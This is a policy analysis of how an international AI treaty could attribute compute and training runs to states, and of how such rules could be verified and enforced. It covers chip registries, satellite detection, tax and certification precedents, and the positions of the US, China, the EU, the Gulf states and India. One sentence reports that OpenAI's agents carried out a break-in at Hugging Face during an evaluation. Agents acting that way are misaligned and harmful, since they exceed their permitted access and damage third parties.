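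| State | Territorial count | Minus exports | Plus imports | Consumption count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| EU | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The results match the deployment-market rule, which is consumption-based accounting for AI. The American count falls by half, whereas switching to consumption-based accounting raised the American share of carbon emissions by one percentage point in 2012. The change can be much larger for AI because one data centre can serve customers on every continent, while most of what a country's power stations and factories produce is for people at home. The real effect would depend on the developers and on how the treaty measured use.

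An American negotiator could make almost the same argument as Li, that American companies make these models for the world, so the world should take its share of the count. India would then have good reason to give Runge-Metzger's answer and ask for the power to demand safety tests from OpenAI or refuse a release. The United States would probably dislike that, just as Runge-Metzger expected China to dislike European control over its factories.

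Under the consumption principle, China's count would depend on how much foreigners use its models. If 40% of the use of a Chinese developer's models were abroad, China would subtract 40% of that developer's compute from its total, then add a share for any foreign models its own people used. China would have difficulty proving the foreign use, because nobody has a full count of how much people use downloaded models such as K3. Unless the treaty accepted estimates, China might have to keep all the compute for the models it gives away in its total.

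The EU has already done for AI something close to what it did for carbon. The AI Act sets conditions for foreign developers who want to sell in Europe, but it counts none of their compute against the EU. The EU has little reason to trade that for a treaty that would count compute against it, unless the treaty also gave it more power than it has now.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Making another tonne of steel releases more carbon, but a training run takes the same compute no matter how many people use the model. This makes it harder to justify attributing AI development to importing countries than attributing carbon emissions to them.

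Düvel and García-Portela consider consumption-based accounting fairer because the consumers of traded goods tend to be richer, know more about the harm and find it easier to avoid. With AI, the developer has the test results and can decide not to train the model, while a student using it in Delhi knows little about its risks and has no influence over its training. Their tests of knowledge and avoidability would therefore mostly favour counting AI development against the developer's country, though their paper is about emissions and does not discuss AI.

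Permit trading can work for carbon dioxide because the gas has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, so a cut in India can make up for an increase in Germany. But if one laboratory trains a model that helps people make biological weapons, running fewer chips elsewhere does not make up for it. Steckel and colleagues' finding that the choice of count need not matter therefore applies only to an AI treaty that limits total compute and lets states trade their allowances, not to decisions about whether a particular model is safe enough to train or release.

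Taxing AI at the border would be difficult too. A customs officer can hold a shipment of steel until someone declares its emissions. A model's answers arrive over the internet, often through another company's product, and nothing in them shows how much compute went into training. An importing government could tax the subscription or require the seller to report the compute used, but it would still depend on the developer for that figure.

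No treaty yet counts AI development against any state, so AI negotiators can choose a rule without taking an existing advantage away from anyone. Climate negotiators lacked that freedom in 2009, when Li was asking governments to replace an accounting system they already used. Once limits or payments are based on one rule, the states that benefit from it will have a reason to resist another.

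## Which rules can be checked and enforced

Governments kept counting carbon emissions by territory partly because each could measure and regulate what its own industries burned. Other governments must also be able to check a count of AI development, and the responsible state must be able to act on it. The territorial rule best meets both requirements, but only for large data centres, and foreign inspectors can't yet prove what the chips inside are computing.

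### Four tests

A rule is easier to enforce if outsiders can observe what it counts, the responsible state can stop the activity, the rule assigns every project to exactly one state, and the count stays accurate when someone tries to evade it. The answers in the table are judgements.

| Test | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule | Deployment-market rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
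| Can outsiders observe what it counts? | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones | Nationality usually, compute used only roughly | Roughly, from sales records | Whether a model is on sale, but not how much people use it |
| Can the responsible state stop the activity? | Yes, on its own territory | Yes, until the weights are public | Only by making the owner cut off the tenant | No, it can only refuse the product |
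| Does every project fall to exactly one state? | No, if a run uses several countries | Yes, except for some joint ventures | No, if the chips have owners from several states | No, and an unreleased model falls to none |
| Does the count survive an attempt to escape? | Not if the chips go to a non-member | Mostly, if it looks to the ultimate parent | No, because the owner can sell the chips and lease them back | Yes for paid services, no for downloads |

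The single-state test matters most when the treaty divides a quota or a bill, because a project attributed to two states would use up two allowances. If the treaty forbids a project, attributing it to two states does no harm, since either can stop it, but there is a danger that a project is attributed to no state and none is responsible for stopping it.

### Finding the chips

Governments can look for chips with or without the suspected country's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a survey published on a discussion forum, divides methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the country's permission, and those that rely on rules about the hardware itself.

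Satellites can observe data centres without the host state's permission. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents has a large footprint, its own electrical substations and a visible heat signature. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about that size. Such a site draws a little under 10 megawatts, based on the power use of the clusters described earlier.

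Electricity is another clue, because large sites need transmission lines that show up even in public satellite images, and burying the lines would also be visible. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it. Inspectors also can't tell from a power reading whose model is running.

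The draft's appendix rates methods by how well they would help foreign governments find clusters of different sizes. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. The last column shows how long each cluster would take to reach 10^24 operations, the limit above which the draft bans training.

| H100-equivalents | Satellites | Electricity monitoring | Supply-chain records | Inspections | Time to 10^24 operations |
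|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | 12 days |
| 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | 117 days |
| 16 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | 2 years |

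Public lists of data centres are far from complete. In early 2026, Epoch AI's list of large sites covered only a minority of the world's estimated AI compute.

Customs data cover more chips but can miss a lot. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. Reported imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips Americans use. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and many probably arrive inside finished products, so a count of AI chips has to include imports of whole servers. Even then, the count is approximate. China's share is 10% in the customs-based count and 15% in the earlier cluster count.

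A chip registry would be more precise. Under the MIRI draft, each government would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then check the serial numbers against the machines on site. A registry wouldn't reveal undeclared clusters, though, so inspectors would still need sales records and tips from informants.

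The draft's 120-day deadline for governments to find and register all of these clusters looks too short, and even a government that tried hard would probably miss it. According to the draft's appendix, registering the smallest clusters is expected to take until the second year.

Large-scale on-site inspection has a precedent in nuclear power. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency one by one. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals could show that nobody had removed chips from a data centre, but not what the chips were doing.

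### Finding the developer, owner and user

Company registers usually show where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. They are less helpful for finding the ultimate parent, especially if it is a private company or a fund abroad.

A treaty body would need the rental contract to know which company uses a cluster, and these contracts are normally private. Moonshot's alleged lease in Qingyang became known only because Bloomberg saw the financing documents. Even if cloud companies had to name their large customers, a customer might be renting for somebody else.

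Sales records are the best evidence of ownership, but they often end before the chips reach their final owner. Chip companies mostly don't publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from revenue. The companies record that revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Nvidia's figures by billing location are also a poor guide to where the chips go, as its Singapore revenue showed.

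Scher and colleagues would require records from chip makers, distributors and server companies for the previous few years. Domestic authorities would see the full records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. The records should identify the buyers of most chips, but a later sale or lease would require new paperwork.

Epoch AI's published intervals show how much outsiders can work out without such records. The last column is the top of each 90% interval divided by the bottom.

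| Estimate | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's compute | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind's compute | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 | 5.5 |

SpaceXAI's interval is probably the narrowest because xAI owned most of the compute it used and Epoch AI could estimate the size of xAI's Colossus cluster from the data centre's capacity. Use is therefore easiest to estimate when one company both owns and uses the compute in a data centre.

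These errors are large compared with the cuts a treaty might require. If OpenAI cut its compute by 25%, from 1.74 million to about 1.31 million H100-equivalents, the new figure would still be inside the interval around the old estimate. Epoch AI warns that some of its errors are shared, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which has more compute. For the same reason, a cut might be easier to detect than the exact level is to estimate. But no government should rely on revenue-based estimates alone to accuse another of cheating.

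The deployment-market rule has the worst data. Anyone can see whether a company sells a model in India, but resale and free downloads hide how much Indians use it.

### Who can stop a training run

The host state can act directly on the machines by cutting the power or sending police into the building. On the assumptions behind the draft's figures, a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take almost four months, so a government that knew about it would have time to act.

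A shorter run on the same cluster could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. The draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, which would be too late to stop such a run. Only people or equipment already in the building could stop it, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring on site.

The host state can't stop a developer from copying a half-trained model to another country and continuing to train it there. The developer's engineers may never have visited the host state.

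The home state can order the company to stop, fine it, and prosecute the staff within its reach, even when the company works abroad. Anthropic obeyed the American order of June 2026 on the day it arrived. The number of people to watch may also be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the research their treaty would restrict.

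A home state can't enter a data centre abroad without the host's permission. It has less control over foreign employees and anyone who emigrates, and it can't recall published weights.

Under the chip-ownership rule, the responsible state would have to act through the owner. A cloud company can usually cut off a customer remotely, so an order to Microsoft or Oracle could work. An order to a bank or a special-purpose company might not, because the owner may not know how to operate its machines.

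The states that supply chips can refuse to sell more. They are in a strong position because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. Two or three companies dominate the memory these chips need. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that international cooperation might not be necessary if the United States kept its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security around model weights.

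Refusing to sell a state more chips can't stop a training run already under way, because installed chips typically last a few years. Chip factories last much longer. The MIRI draft therefore approves chip sales between members by default but requires its executive council to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment. Without that requirement, a state could join, build up its own chip industry and leave.

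A market state can block the sale of a finished model, but it can't stop a training run under way or restrict a model the developer keeps for itself. The 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of large deployments that might not be public.

Once a run has begun, only the host state, the home state, and an owner's state whose cloud company controls the machines can reliably stop it. This is a strong argument for using the territorial or company-nationality rule to assign a duty to prevent dangerous training. Control matters less for payments, because a market state can make them without it.

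### The duties in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft aims to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about three times the permitted amount. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

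The draft requires each member to stop any entity "within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limit, but none of its 20 definitions covers jurisdiction. Its first article refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that a member is responsible for more than its territory. If a Chinese company tried to train a model above the limit in Thailand, Thailand would clearly have to stop it. China might also have to, but the wording is ambiguous.

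The duties on chips depend mostly on where the chips are. A government must move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities, and give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even within the country. Private companies can keep their chips, though a small owner might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. A change of owner would therefore not affect the monitoring, so companies could not avoid it through sale and leaseback, the easiest way around the chip-ownership rule.

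For restricted research, members must not fund, host, supervise, publish or otherwise assist prohibited work. For example, if a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop the part within its reach, so a ban would have three chances to stop the project.

Most of the authority would go to the United States and China, which would be the first members of the executive council and would each have a veto over the treaty's technical body. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If G42 wanted to train such a model in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have to report it in advance and admit the inspectors, and either the United States or China could block it. The council's members would, however, pay the regular budget.

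The articles on training, chips and research give a state no duty or power merely because its people use a model. India would gain a say only if it joined the council or the council invited it to deliberate.

### What works now and what still needs research

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool computing resources, as well as agreements to share chips if the sender accepts the risk of misuse.

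The report divides verification between a "Prover", the state that has to show it is complying, and a "Verifier", the state that checks. Many agreements would give each state both roles. The report doesn't choose an attribution rule, but the host state would have to cooperate under any of them because the checks take place in data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposed certifying whole jurisdictions.

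The main difficulty is to check a computation without exposing company or military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. As the chips work, hardware in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the code and data used without revealing them.
2. The Prover sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected.
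3. The neutral data centre confirms that they match the commitment and runs the Verifier's tests on them.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Several leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that can produce the commitments and keep the data private. Researchers do not yet know whether these features would withstand attacks by a determined government. The neutral data centre is still being planned.

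The commitments could also come from separate devices attached to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install these devices in as little as several months, because the devices don't need the most advanced chips and both sides could inspect them. But nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to use them on a large scale. Adding new monitoring features to AI chips would take several years, and a government might fear that the features had a hidden purpose. Chips also can't yet report their location reliably. That would need new firmware (the software built into the hardware), which an owner could decline to install.

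*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more than 20 verification mechanisms, including analogue sensors that would measure how much computing a chip does. It combines them into six layers, each meant to cover the whole verification task, and notes that a system is only as robust as its weakest part. An excellent check on declared chips would be of little use if a country could hide a large undeclared site.

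The MIRI draft has a fallback that needs almost no new technology. If inspectors can't verify what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors confirm that it stays off. Another option is to connect chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a cluster wired this way could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Both measures are simple to check but would be very expensive for the owners. Harack and colleagues also doubt that human inspectors are secure and reliable enough for an agreement to depend on them alone.

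The draft concentrates on training because it judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. It warned that a treaty would also have to control inference once models could cause catastrophic harm without further training. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a catastrophe, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, not a training run. A treaty written now would probably need some checks on inference, which is harder to check than training because a permitted task and a dangerous one can look alike from outside.

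### Small and dispersed training runs

A common objection to location checks is that developers will spread training over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that dispersed training will work with almost no loss of efficiency, so that they can test their proposals under difficult conditions. This assumption isn't evidence that dispersed training already works that well. If it does, inspectors must cover small data centres too.

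On Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^27 operations would need 100,000 H100-equivalents for 117 days, even if spreading them out didn't reduce efficiency. Hiding them in clusters of 16 would take 6,250 sites, which would all have to be linked and kept running. Ten sites of 10,000 would be visible to satellites. The main difficulty is a hundred sites of 1,000, because each would use less than a megawatt and might look like an ordinary commercial building.

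The developer would still have to get the chips. They would cost about $3 billion at the draft's price of $500,000 for 16, and a purchase that large should appear in sales records. It might not appear there in China, where smugglers had brought in more than six times as much compute as these chips would provide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Three provisions in the draft are meant to close the gap. The draft treats separate chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. It limits their combined memory as well as their speed, and it bans research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The network rule is sensible, but inspectors could apply it only after finding the sites. The research ban would be harder to police, since some of the same methods could help companies link large, declared data centres.

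Small sites will also become more capable. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of assurance, a treaty that initially required monitoring of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to extend it to clusters of about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four, when satellites would no longer help.

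Dispersed training is therefore a weak objection to a treaty that covers only the largest runs today, but a strong objection to one that relies on satellites for a decade. A company that splits a run among a hundred buildings still needs people to buy the chips, connect the sites and repair the machines, and Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments at every cluster size. The home state is often best placed to protect whistleblowers, but it has the most reason not to if the project is its own.

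## Which rules governments would accept, and how rules can be combined

Inspectors can check a count only if governments let them in, so it matters which attribution rules governments would accept. No government discussed here has said publicly which it would accept, so their preferences have to be inferred from their interests and conduct. The United States and China would probably choose to supervise their own companies. The EU and India would gain more from power over the models sold to them, and the Gulf hosts depend on a steady supply of chips. Since no single rule provides all of this, a treaty would probably have to combine several.

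### What the United States has signed and refused

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
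2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can presumably choose its own. The text does leave open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law.

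These commitments apply to a company wherever it trains its models, so the accord resembles a company-nationality rule with very light obligations. Google's chief executive signed it, and if his signature covers Google DeepMind, the London laboratory counts as part of an American company under the accord.

Trump is much less willing to accept outside supervision. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if he objects to an international regulator but not to a bargain between two governments.

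At the same briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, the United States would have nearly the same total under the territorial and chip-ownership rules, and the UAE could lose its American tenants. But the export rule that took effect the day before makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to import chips into Malaysia and four other countries. The remark is weak evidence of policy until the administration publishes an order.

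The United States appears to prefer a company-nationality rule under which American officials supervise American developers and nobody sets a limit. If there had to be a limit, counting by users would disadvantage the United States least, but it would also give India and the EU a reason to demand a say.

### China's position and the dialogue since September

China has asked for international rules more often than the United States has. It proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. A year later, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither proposal includes a method for counting AI development.

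The U.S. and China had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That week they made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round in November.

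On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times).

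Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By the end of the month, neither government had explained how this would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes reports that China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. Another meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

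None of these agreements limits compute, so none of them needed a full attribution rule. The incident channel raises the attribution question on a smaller scale. If agents run by a Chinese company in a Malaysian data centre broke into an American hospital, somebody would have to warn Washington. Malaysia is not part of the channel, so the channel works best if each government is responsible for its own companies, but the published wording doesn't settle whether it is.

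China opposes the November rule but could still accept counting by nationality, since a treaty could use the same test to give Beijing, rather than Washington, authority over Moonshot's work abroad. Under a compute limit, though, China would probably prefer to count by location or ownership, which would leave the chips its companies rent abroad out of its total.

Both countries are more likely to accept inspection than the present mood suggests. They joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, and an AI treaty would probably face a demand for the same exception.

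### The EU, the Gulf hosts and India

The AI Act already gives the EU authority over foreign developers. The EU has also signed the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which sets no compute limits and lets governments exempt national security. It therefore seems willing to accept treaty duties that resemble its own law. It would find a freeze on compute much harder to accept, because Europe hopes to build many more data centres.

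The UAE has tied itself closely to the United States. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, along with the United States and eight other countries, including India, Qatar and Britain. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the EU is on the list of signatories in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The UAE has also accepted American conditions on who may use imported chips. Since it has accepted this much for its chip supply, it would probably sign a treaty that secured the supply, even one with inspections.

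Saudi Arabia has signalled that it might trade some territorial authority for investment. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft law under which a foreign state's law could govern data in certain data centres on Saudi soil. If Saudi Arabia would accept that, it might also let the foreign state supervise a training run there. However, the draft concerns data, and a treaty that counted the run against Saudi Arabia would require a larger concession.

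India has already tried to claim taxing authority based on users. Under its income-tax law, a foreign company can have a taxable presence in India if it has 300,000 users there, unless a tax treaty prevents this. India also taxed foreign companies' online advertising and e-commerce revenue. The US trade representative found the e-commerce levy discriminatory in 2021 and threatened tariffs. India abolished that levy in 2024 and the advertising levy in 2025. This suggests India wants a market state's rights but will give some of them up when the United States objects strongly enough.

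All the preferences in this table are inferred. The middle column assumes that a treaty makes every state cut its count by the same percentage.

| State | Preferred rule for a cut in compute | Preferred rule for authority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deployment-market, counted by users | Company-nationality |
| China | Territorial or chip-ownership | Company-nationality |
| EU | Company-nationality | Deployment-market |
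| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Company-nationality | Territorial |
| India | Any except deployment-market | Deployment-market |

The United States and China agree in the last column of the table, so a bilateral deal on supervision is more likely than one on limits. But such a deal would give the other governments in the table none of the authority they want.

### Giving one state the first claim

The OECD's global minimum tax gives several states, in a fixed order, a right to tax the same profit. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate.

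Suppose an AI company's subsidiary earns $100 million in a host state that taxes it at 5%. The subsidiary pays $5 million, $10 million less than the 15% minimum. (The real calculation first subtracts an allowance for payroll and physical assets.) The host can collect the $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's state can. If that state doesn't either, other states where the group operates can.

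| States that have adopted the tax | Host collects | Parent's state collects | Other states collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| All except the host | 0 | $10 million | 0 |
| Only the other states | 0 | 0 | $10 million |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other states divide the money by a formula that gives equal weight to employees and tangible assets. If Germany and Japan are the only two such states, and Germany has 60% of the employees and 30% of the assets, Germany gets 45%, or $4.5 million, and Japan gets the remaining $5.5 million.

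The order gives the host a good reason to collect the $10 million itself, because the company will pay it anyway. The UAE introduced its own 15% top-up tax in January 2025.

The United States then obtained an exemption. Trump declared in January 2025 that the tax deal had no force in the United States. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the third claim against American companies, but dropped it after the G7 governments promised an exemption that June. In January 2026 the more than 140 countries that negotiate these rules agreed to the details. Corporate groups with an American parent no longer face the second and third claims, but a host state can still collect the first. In the example, if the host doesn't collect the $10 million, nobody does, apart from whatever the United States collects through its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is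 not a full substitute, because it lets a company average its high-taxed and low-taxed countries together.

An AI treaty could use the same order for supervision. If OpenAI planned a large run at Stargate UAE, the UAE would have 30 days to obtain the safety tests and approve or refuse the run. If it did nothing, the United States would have the next 30 days to do so. If neither acted, market states could refuse the finished model. This would work for approvals and reports, which can wait, but it would be too slow in an emergency. A large cluster can pass a strict training limit within hours, so the host and home states would both need the power to stop a run immediately.

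The host's incentive is also weaker than in tax, because a host that collects a top-up tax gains $10 million, while one that refuses a training run loses a customer. A supervision fee, paid to whichever state supervises the run, would narrow this difference.

The United States might join if it got a similar exemption, but market states would then lose their backstop against American developers. China would surely ask for the same exemption. If both got one, the backstop would apply only to developers from the few other countries that have any. China and India both belong to the group that agreed to the minimum tax, but neither mainland China nor India had enacted it by January 2026, so membership alone would be weak evidence that a country will apply a rule.

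The tax precedent is encouraging for a Gulf host because the host's claim survived the American exemption. The UAE can demand a fee or a report from an American company that has buildings and contracts in Abu Dhabi. Refusing to allow an important training run would be riskier, because Washington could respond by delaying the next shipment of chips. The host's first claim would therefore be worth more if the treaty also forbade the home state to retaliate when the host used it.

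India and other importing countries would have the last claim, and with an exemption they would have almost no claim against the companies that make most of the models they use. In return for their consent, they could ask to be told whenever a claim passes from one state to the next. A notice that neither the UAE nor the United States had checked a model would help an Indian hospital decide whether to buy it.

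### Certifying a state's regulation

Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal would make trade depend on whether a state regulates AI properly. It covers civilian AI and works as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for AI and write them into their own laws.
2. Each state licenses and supervises the developers in its jurisdiction.
3. A new International AI Organization examines each state's regulation and certifies the state. It does not certify individual companies or models.
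4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to uncertified states.
6. The organisation can make both trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state which keeps trading with outsiders loses its own certificate.

An attribution rule is still necessary. If Moonshot did train K3 partly in Thailand, an importer would have to know whether the Chinese or the Thai certificate matters. Requiring both is safest, because then both regulators have to be good enough.

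Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the rating in April 2015. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to press their government for reform.

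The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It put the UAE on its list for increased monitoring in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024, after reforms. The UAE had no seat of its own on the task force at the time. The UAE's experience suggests that certification can change a Gulf government's behaviour, and that the government may have little say in the standard.

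The same body has been more lenient with the United States, a stronger state. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it never put the country on the list. An AI organisation would find it even harder to withdraw an American certificate. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a country that banned American AI would lose most of the AI services it uses. The threat of withdrawal works against Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but hardly at all against the United States, where the most AI development takes place.

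The United States already does part of this on its own. The Vanguard reports that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls and may respond with import restrictions. It can add countries to the five that now need licences, according to the National Law Review. The rule also sorts chip designers by where they are headquartered. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot get the "authorized" status open to those from closer partners, although Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same week. An international certificate would at least give such a country published standards and someone to appeal to.

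Enforcing the import ban would be difficult. A Vietnamese factory might design a shoe with an uncertified model, and nothing in the shoe would show it. The ban could cover only AI services, but then it would put less pressure on uncertified states. Anyone could also download an uncertified model with published weights. An exporter hit by the ban could complain that it breaks the World Trade Organization's rules against discrimination. Those rules have exceptions for public safety and national security, but the organisation's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a dispute might never get a final ruling.

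The United States and China might both join if each trusted the other not to use the certificate as a trade weapon, but that trust is hard to imagine while they are in a dispute over chips. Together they host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so few countries could stay out of a club that included both. If they formed separate clubs, each would certify its friends. A country such as the UAE might then have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, as it already does to some extent.

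Certification would give a Gulf host a treaty right, which it lacks today, to buy chips as long as it meets the standard. Its inspectors could also tell an American tenant that a breach would endanger the whole country's certificate, which is a stronger argument than a threat to cancel the lease. Certification would not protect the host if Washington ignored the organisation.

Importing countries would get access to certified models and some assurance that a competent regulator had supervised them, but they would have to pay for their own regulator. For Kenya, that could cost more than the assurance is worth, so the treaty might give countries without large data centres a simplified certificate and a vote on the standards.

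### Splitting the charge between producer and user

A formula can divide responsibility for development between the states that produce a model and the states that use it:

charge = p × the state's producer count + (1 − p) × the state's user count

When p is 0.5, production and use each count for half. The table applies this split to the invented American developer with 100 units of compute, attributing production by the territorial rule and use by revenue.

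| State | Half of producer count | Half of user count | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| UAE | 10 | Within "elsewhere" | 10 |
| EU | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Japan | 5 | Within "elsewhere" | 5 |
| India | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The total is right only if every state defines production the same way. Suppose the treaty sets quotas in proportion to past counts, so each state reports under whichever rule gives it the highest count. The United States claims all 100 units because the developer is American, while the UAE, the EU and Japan claim the 40 units on their territory. Production claims then total 140 units. Half of that is 70, and the user half adds 50, so the treaty body records 120 units for 100 units of compute.

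If the treaty required cuts instead, states would report as little as possible. The United States would declare only the 60 units on its territory, and the other hosts would say that the company isn't theirs. The reported total would be 80 units (30 plus 50), and 20 would go unreported.

Resale can cause double counting on the user side. In *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2007), Manfred Lenzen and colleagues proposed solving this problem for carbon by having each company in a supply chain keep part of the responsibility and pass on the rest. If an American model goes through an Indian software company to shops in Kenya, and each seller keeps half, the United States is assigned 50 of every 100 units, and India and Kenya 25 each. The total stays at 100 however long the chain is, but every company has to disclose its customers.

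Governments have tried a producer–user formula in tax, and it failed. A companion to the OECD's minimum tax would have covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. A quarter of the profit above 10% of revenue would have become taxable in the countries where their customers were. For a company with revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion, €20 billion would have been above the threshold, and its customers' countries would have shared the right to tax €5 billion of that. Negotiators published the text in 2023 but missed their 2024 deadline for signing it. The agreement could not realistically enter into force without the United States, where many of the companies are based.

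That formula would have moved tax revenue away from the United States, whereas an AI formula would reduce its burden, from 60 units to 45 in the example. An American government that had already accepted a limit might therefore like it. China's gain would depend on proving how much foreigners use its models, which is difficult for models that are free to download. The two governments would probably also disagree about p. A state whose models sell well abroad would want p to be low, but a state that can't document its foreign users would gain little from lowering it.

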